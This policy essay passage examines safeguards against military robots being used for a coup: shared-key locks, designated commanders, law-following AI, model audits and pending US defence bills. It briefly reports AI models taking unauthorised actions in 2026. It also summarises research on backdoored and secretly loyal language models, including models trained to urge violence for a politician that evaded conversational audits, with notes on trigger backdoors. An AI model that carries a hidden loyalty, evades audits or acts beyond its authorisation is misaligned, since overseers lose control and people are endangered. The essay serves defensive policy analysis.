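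The Senate's defence bill would create a robot command that fits this proposal fairly well. The command would train units and develop doctrine, but the robots would go into action "through other combatant commands", according to Liang (2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The officer who prepared the robots would therefore not direct all of them in battle.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, partly works against the aim of keeping robots from serving one person. It would make a "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks and give that officer ultimate control over the use of force. After an unlawful attack, investigators would know whom to question. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with command authority over the weapon. If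 one general headed the entire robot force, he could therefore be the designated commander for every machine in it. The president, as a civilian, could not hold the role, but he could still give orders to the general.

### Locks that several people must open

Nuclear weapons have coded locks, and an army could put similar locks on its robots. Engineers can use existing cryptography to split a key among five officials so that any three of them, but no fewer, can open the lock.

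The choice of numbers matters a lot. Suppose each official has a 90 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes and a 20 per cent chance of joining a plot, and that everyone who answers approves a lawful order.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a lawful order gets through in ten minutes | Chance that plotters get enough approvals |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two officials | 81% | 4% |
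| Any three of five officials | 99% | 6% |
| All five officials | 59% | 0.03% |

Requiring approval from three of five officials is more reliable in an emergency than depending on one person, and much safer against plotters. The calculation assumes that the officials decide independently, which they would not do if the president had picked all five for their loyalty. They should therefore come from different institutions, because a general, a judge and the leaders of the legislature are harder to corrupt together than five generals.

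Such a lock would be too slow for routine supply runs, but it is better suited to rare and dangerous actions, such as moving armed robots into the capital, replacing their software or changing the list of people whose orders they accept. A lock limited to these actions would hardly affect troops at the front.

The lock could fail in several ways. False signals can fool a robot that uses satellite navigation to tell whether it is in the capital, as Todd Humphreys' team showed with a police drone. An engineer who can update the lock's software can remove the lock, so software changes should need the same approvals as opening the lock. Plotters with a workshop could replace the electronics, though doing this to thousands of robots would be slow and hard to hide.

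The army also has to decide who can stop the robots. It makes sense to require fewer people to stop them than to send them out, because a mistaken halt is usually less harmful than a massacre. But if one official could halt every robot, a single traitor could disarm the country during an invasion.

### Robots that refuse illegal orders

In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed "law-following AI" in the *Fordham Law Review*. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which analyses the proposal, describes their argument that advanced AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee who commits a crime for his employer is still responsible for it, because otherwise an employer could profit from crimes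 by having somebody else commit them.

Forethought makes the same recommendation and adds that AI should refuse to take part in military coups. Developers would write the rule into a model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. Several independent teams would then try to trick the model into breaking the rule. Governments could require these steps in contracts or by law.

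A law-following robot could refuse an illegal order even if every officer above it had joined a coup plot. But *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on intent, a concept that does not carry over simply to machines. The robot may also have to judge the intent of the person giving the order. For example, robots around a parliament might be protecting its members or imprisoning them, and the difference may depend on plans that the president has no reason to reveal. Some steps towards a coup are also not crimes. Forethought warns that building a secret loyalty into a model may be one of them, so developers would have to forbid it separately.

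Forethought admits it is unclear how AI should interpret the law when the parties to a dispute contradict each other, as in the Latin American crises Carl Shulman mentioned. Somebody has to tell the robot what the law is, and every candidate for that role has drawbacks.

The defence ministry's lawyers could send robots legal updates, but the president controls those lawyers. Engineers could instead train the law into the robots' model and leave it to interpret the text, but then a few employees of a private company would have shaped its answers, and the legislature might struggle to correct them quickly. The supreme court is a better choice. It could sign its rulings digitally, and robots could check the signature as they would check an order. But judges may need days to rule, while a coup can take one night, and a leader planning a self-coup may first fill the court with supporters, as happened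 in Venezuela.

A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. Robots could refuse to use force against the legislature, the courts or election officials, whoever gave the order, unless the supreme court had signed an exception. Engineers can test such a rule much more thoroughly than a general instruction to obey the law. But it would not stop a plotter who used other forces against these institutions. To prevent that, the rule would have to let robots defend the institutions, and the robots would again need someone to tell them who the attacker was.

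### Searching for hidden loyalties

A robot with a secret loyalty may pass every test of whether it obeys the law, so Forethought also recommends audits. The auditors should ideally come from outside the company, and should see the model's internal workings, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code.

For some years, researchers have hidden behaviour in AI models to test whether others can detect it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that hidden triggers could survive safety training, and that training meant to remove the triggers could teach a model to conceal them. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave some teams models with hidden objectives to uncover. Tools that examine a model's internal workings could recover the objectives, but asking the model never worked under realistic conditions.

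In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour one politician. The versions had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each was meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even through violence or sabotage, if doing so would help the politician. Otherwise, it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

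The training set had 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model learned to encourage the user. In others it learned to refuse, either because the user did not hold such views or because acting on them would have helped a different politician.

In new conversations that met the conditions, all three models encouraged the user about 70 per cent of the time. They did so in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user did not hold the relevant views, and in at most 1 per cent of those about the wrong politician. The refusals in the training data helped limit the loyalty to the intended politician. A version trained without them served the wrong politician 19 per cent of the time, which would make its loyalty easier to detect.

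Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by talking to them, without examining their internal workings. Their five techniques included asking directly about a loyalty and writing the start of the model's answer. Auditors who did not know the politician's name detected no loyalty in 1,350 answers from the three models, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. Once they knew the name, their highest detection rate was 17 per cent, from direct questions to the middle-sized model, and they still detected no loyalty with many combinations of model and technique. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, also could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals without the name.

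Few people could plausibly be the hidden master of a military robot, which would help an auditor. He could test by name for loyalty to the president, the defence minister and the head of each supplier. The experiment suggests that he would still usually miss a hidden loyalty if he relied on conversation alone.

These were fairly small chat models that only gave advice, so the results may not carry over to larger systems that control weapons. A plotter would also hesitate to rely on a loyalty that fails three times in ten. But a simpler backdoor, activated by a fixed trigger, worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. That kind of backdoor might be enough for a coup, with a coded radio signal as the trigger.

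Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate samples of the conversations for anything worrying. It could pick out planted examples even when they were a small part of the data, though less precisely as their share fell. When they were diluted to about 3 per cent of the data, the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the test conversations. Auditors should see the data before or during training, because a company that planted the loyalty could show them a clean copy afterwards.

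Forethought suggests dividing the work among separate teams, so that no one person can both write and approve a change. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model and storing copies in several places. The fingerprint is calculated from the whole file, so changing even one number in the model changes it. Officers could then check that their robots run the model that the auditors approved, though this check would not reveal a loyalty that the auditors had missed.

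The Pentagon has begun to set up a general system for assessing AI, but it might not cover a robot force. Last year's defence law requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Software that let a dozen officers direct thousands of robots might not count, even though having so few users is what would make it dangerous.

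Even an AI model that isn't secretly loyal to anyone may act outside its orders. Some AI models took actions in 2026 that nobody had authorised. Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, includes "unauthorized autonomous action" among the incidents it covers. Shared keys and rules about who may give orders cannot restrain a robot that acts without an order, so people also need a way to shut it down that doesn't depend on the robot's own software.

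### Rules that Congress could pass

Forethought wants governments to use advanced AI only for legitimate state functions and under the supervision of several bodies, never to serve a party or entrench the people in office. A company can quickly adopt or drop such a rule, while a law is harder to pass and to repeal. Contracts between governments and suppliers fall in between, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has made it riskier for suppliers to insist on conditions.

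The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill comes closest to a general law on armed robots. Its rules on them are largely based on a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the draft. They would make the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. According to Liang, the main technical requirements are that people can supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system records how it chose its targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

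The Senate bill would also ban the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, as Bloomberg Law reports in *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This ban is the part of the bill most relevant to a coup, but it may have a large exception. Coons and Reed's summary of their own bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, describes its ban as covering only what the military does without a warrant.

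Their summary also says that people must be able to override AI manually until it is about as reliable as a crewed system. That is reasonable for malfunctions, but reliability is a poor test of loyalty. A robot secretly loyal to one person might perform perfectly for years, and the override requirement could lapse before the robot had shown whom it served. Another requirement in the summary, that operators be able to deactivate any deployed system, would be a better permanent rule.

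The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy with procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Its one advantage over the directive is that it would also cover software that recommends targets or helps plan attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate version leaves unclear whether officials could still waive the review.

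Other senators wanted to give named officials more of the decision. Gillibrand's bill would require a senior official to approve high-risk uses of AI in writing, and the secretary of defense to notify Congress 15 days before each category of use begins, or up to 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances. Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill by Elissa Slotkin under which autonomous weapons could kill only if the secretary personally signed a waiver. A signature makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but the secretary would be a weak check on the president, who can fire him. Mark Kelly won the committee's support for requiring "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). A president who ordered a coup could meet this requirement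 by accepting responsibility himself.

None of this is certain to become law. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills will expire if Congress does not agree on a final text by 3 January 2027. In late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported. If they fail, the next Congress will have to start again, but with a majority friendlier to the proposals. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

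### A president orders robots to surround the legislature

In a hypothetical country, the legislature will vote at noon on removing the president. At 8 am he orders 400 armed army robots to surround the building and let nobody in. He says terrorists are planning to attack it, and an emergency law allows the army to protect public buildings. If the robots put his orders first, they set off at once and the vote does not take place.

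Most rules on autonomous weapons would not stop the president, because a human is in control throughout. A requirement for human judgment over lethal force may not apply, because nobody has to fire a shot. In the United States, Gillibrand's bill would not give Congress 15 days' warning, because the notice applies to the first use of a category of AI and the army would already be using these robots. The Senate's ban on tracking and profiling could apply if the robots recognised faces and turned away only the president's opponents, but it might not if they turned everyone away.

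Robots trained to follow the law would have trouble judging the order, because guarding the building is legal but keeping elected members from a vote probably isn't. If the robots checked only the first instruction, they would go to the building. If they checked each step, they might surround it but let the members through, which would defeat the president's purpose. He would tell the robots that the members were in danger, and the speaker would say there was no threat. The narrower rule would settle this more simply, because the robots would refuse to block the doors without a signed supreme court ruling.

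Suppose that no commander holds the keys to more than 100 of the robots. The president needs four commanders to agree, or perhaps three if a thinner ring of robots is enough. One commander asks why the members cannot go inside, where they would be safer. The president dismisses her, but her replacement's keys will not work for three days. He may still get most of what he wants if the other three obey.

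A shared lock would make it harder for a leader to use a false terrorist threat as a reason to bring armed robots into the capital. He would need codes from three of five officials, including the chief justice and the speaker. They would know about any vote he might want to disrupt, and they could call the police to ask about the terrorists. A well-forged intelligence report might still persuade three of them, so they would need some way to check it for themselves.

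Buying from four suppliers makes no difference to an open order like this one. It would matter if one supplier had made its 100 robots secretly loyal to the president. Those robots might go to the building without waiting for codes, and somebody with clear authority would then have to send the other 300 to stop them. An audit could have prevented this only if it had found the loyalty months earlier. A fingerprint check on the morning of the vote could catch a cruder trick, such as new software that the president's technicians installed overnight.

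A safeguard can work even if it only holds for a while. A four-hour delay would give the members enough time to vote, and the commanders would then know that the president had lost his office. The president would therefore do best to start much earlier, by appointing friendly key-holders and persuading the public that the locks endangered the country. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to a coup, but expects this to be harder if nobody can remove them alone and if they have so few drawbacks that he has no good excuse. An attempt to remove them would also give the legislature some warning.

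### Delays and mistaken refusals

Requiring several people to approve an order takes time. If an army needs ten minutes to collect approvals, an attack drone flying at 180 km/h gets 30 kilometres closer before anyone can respond. Defences against missiles and drones should therefore work without shared approval. The Pentagon already exempts many of these defences from its senior review of autonomous weapons.

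Extra safeguards also give an enemy more to attack. If the army needs any three of five officials to release its robots, an enemy can keep it from using them by killing three of the officials or jamming their phones. Naming replacement officials reduces this danger but gives plotters more people to recruit. If robots wait for rulings from a court, a hacker who breaks into the court's system could forge a ruling or block a real one.

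Mistaken refusals may be the greatest threat to the safeguards. If Ukraine's ground robots wrongly refused one lawful order in a thousand, then at October's rate of 31,398 missions they would refuse about 31 a month, or one a day, and some of those refusals would leave soldiers without ammunition. An order to help with a coup might come once in several decades, so almost every refusal officers saw would be a mistake, and they would soon demand an override. If one commander could use the override alone, a commander plotting a coup could use it to make the robots obey.

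Secretary Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, declared in his January memo on AI that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. This argument is reasonable for weapons at the front, where a robot that is slow to act may get soldiers killed. It is much weaker for armed robots in the country's own capital, where lawful commanders should rarely need them in a hurry and can usually call on the police. A lock that applied only in the capital would hardly hinder the army in a foreign war.
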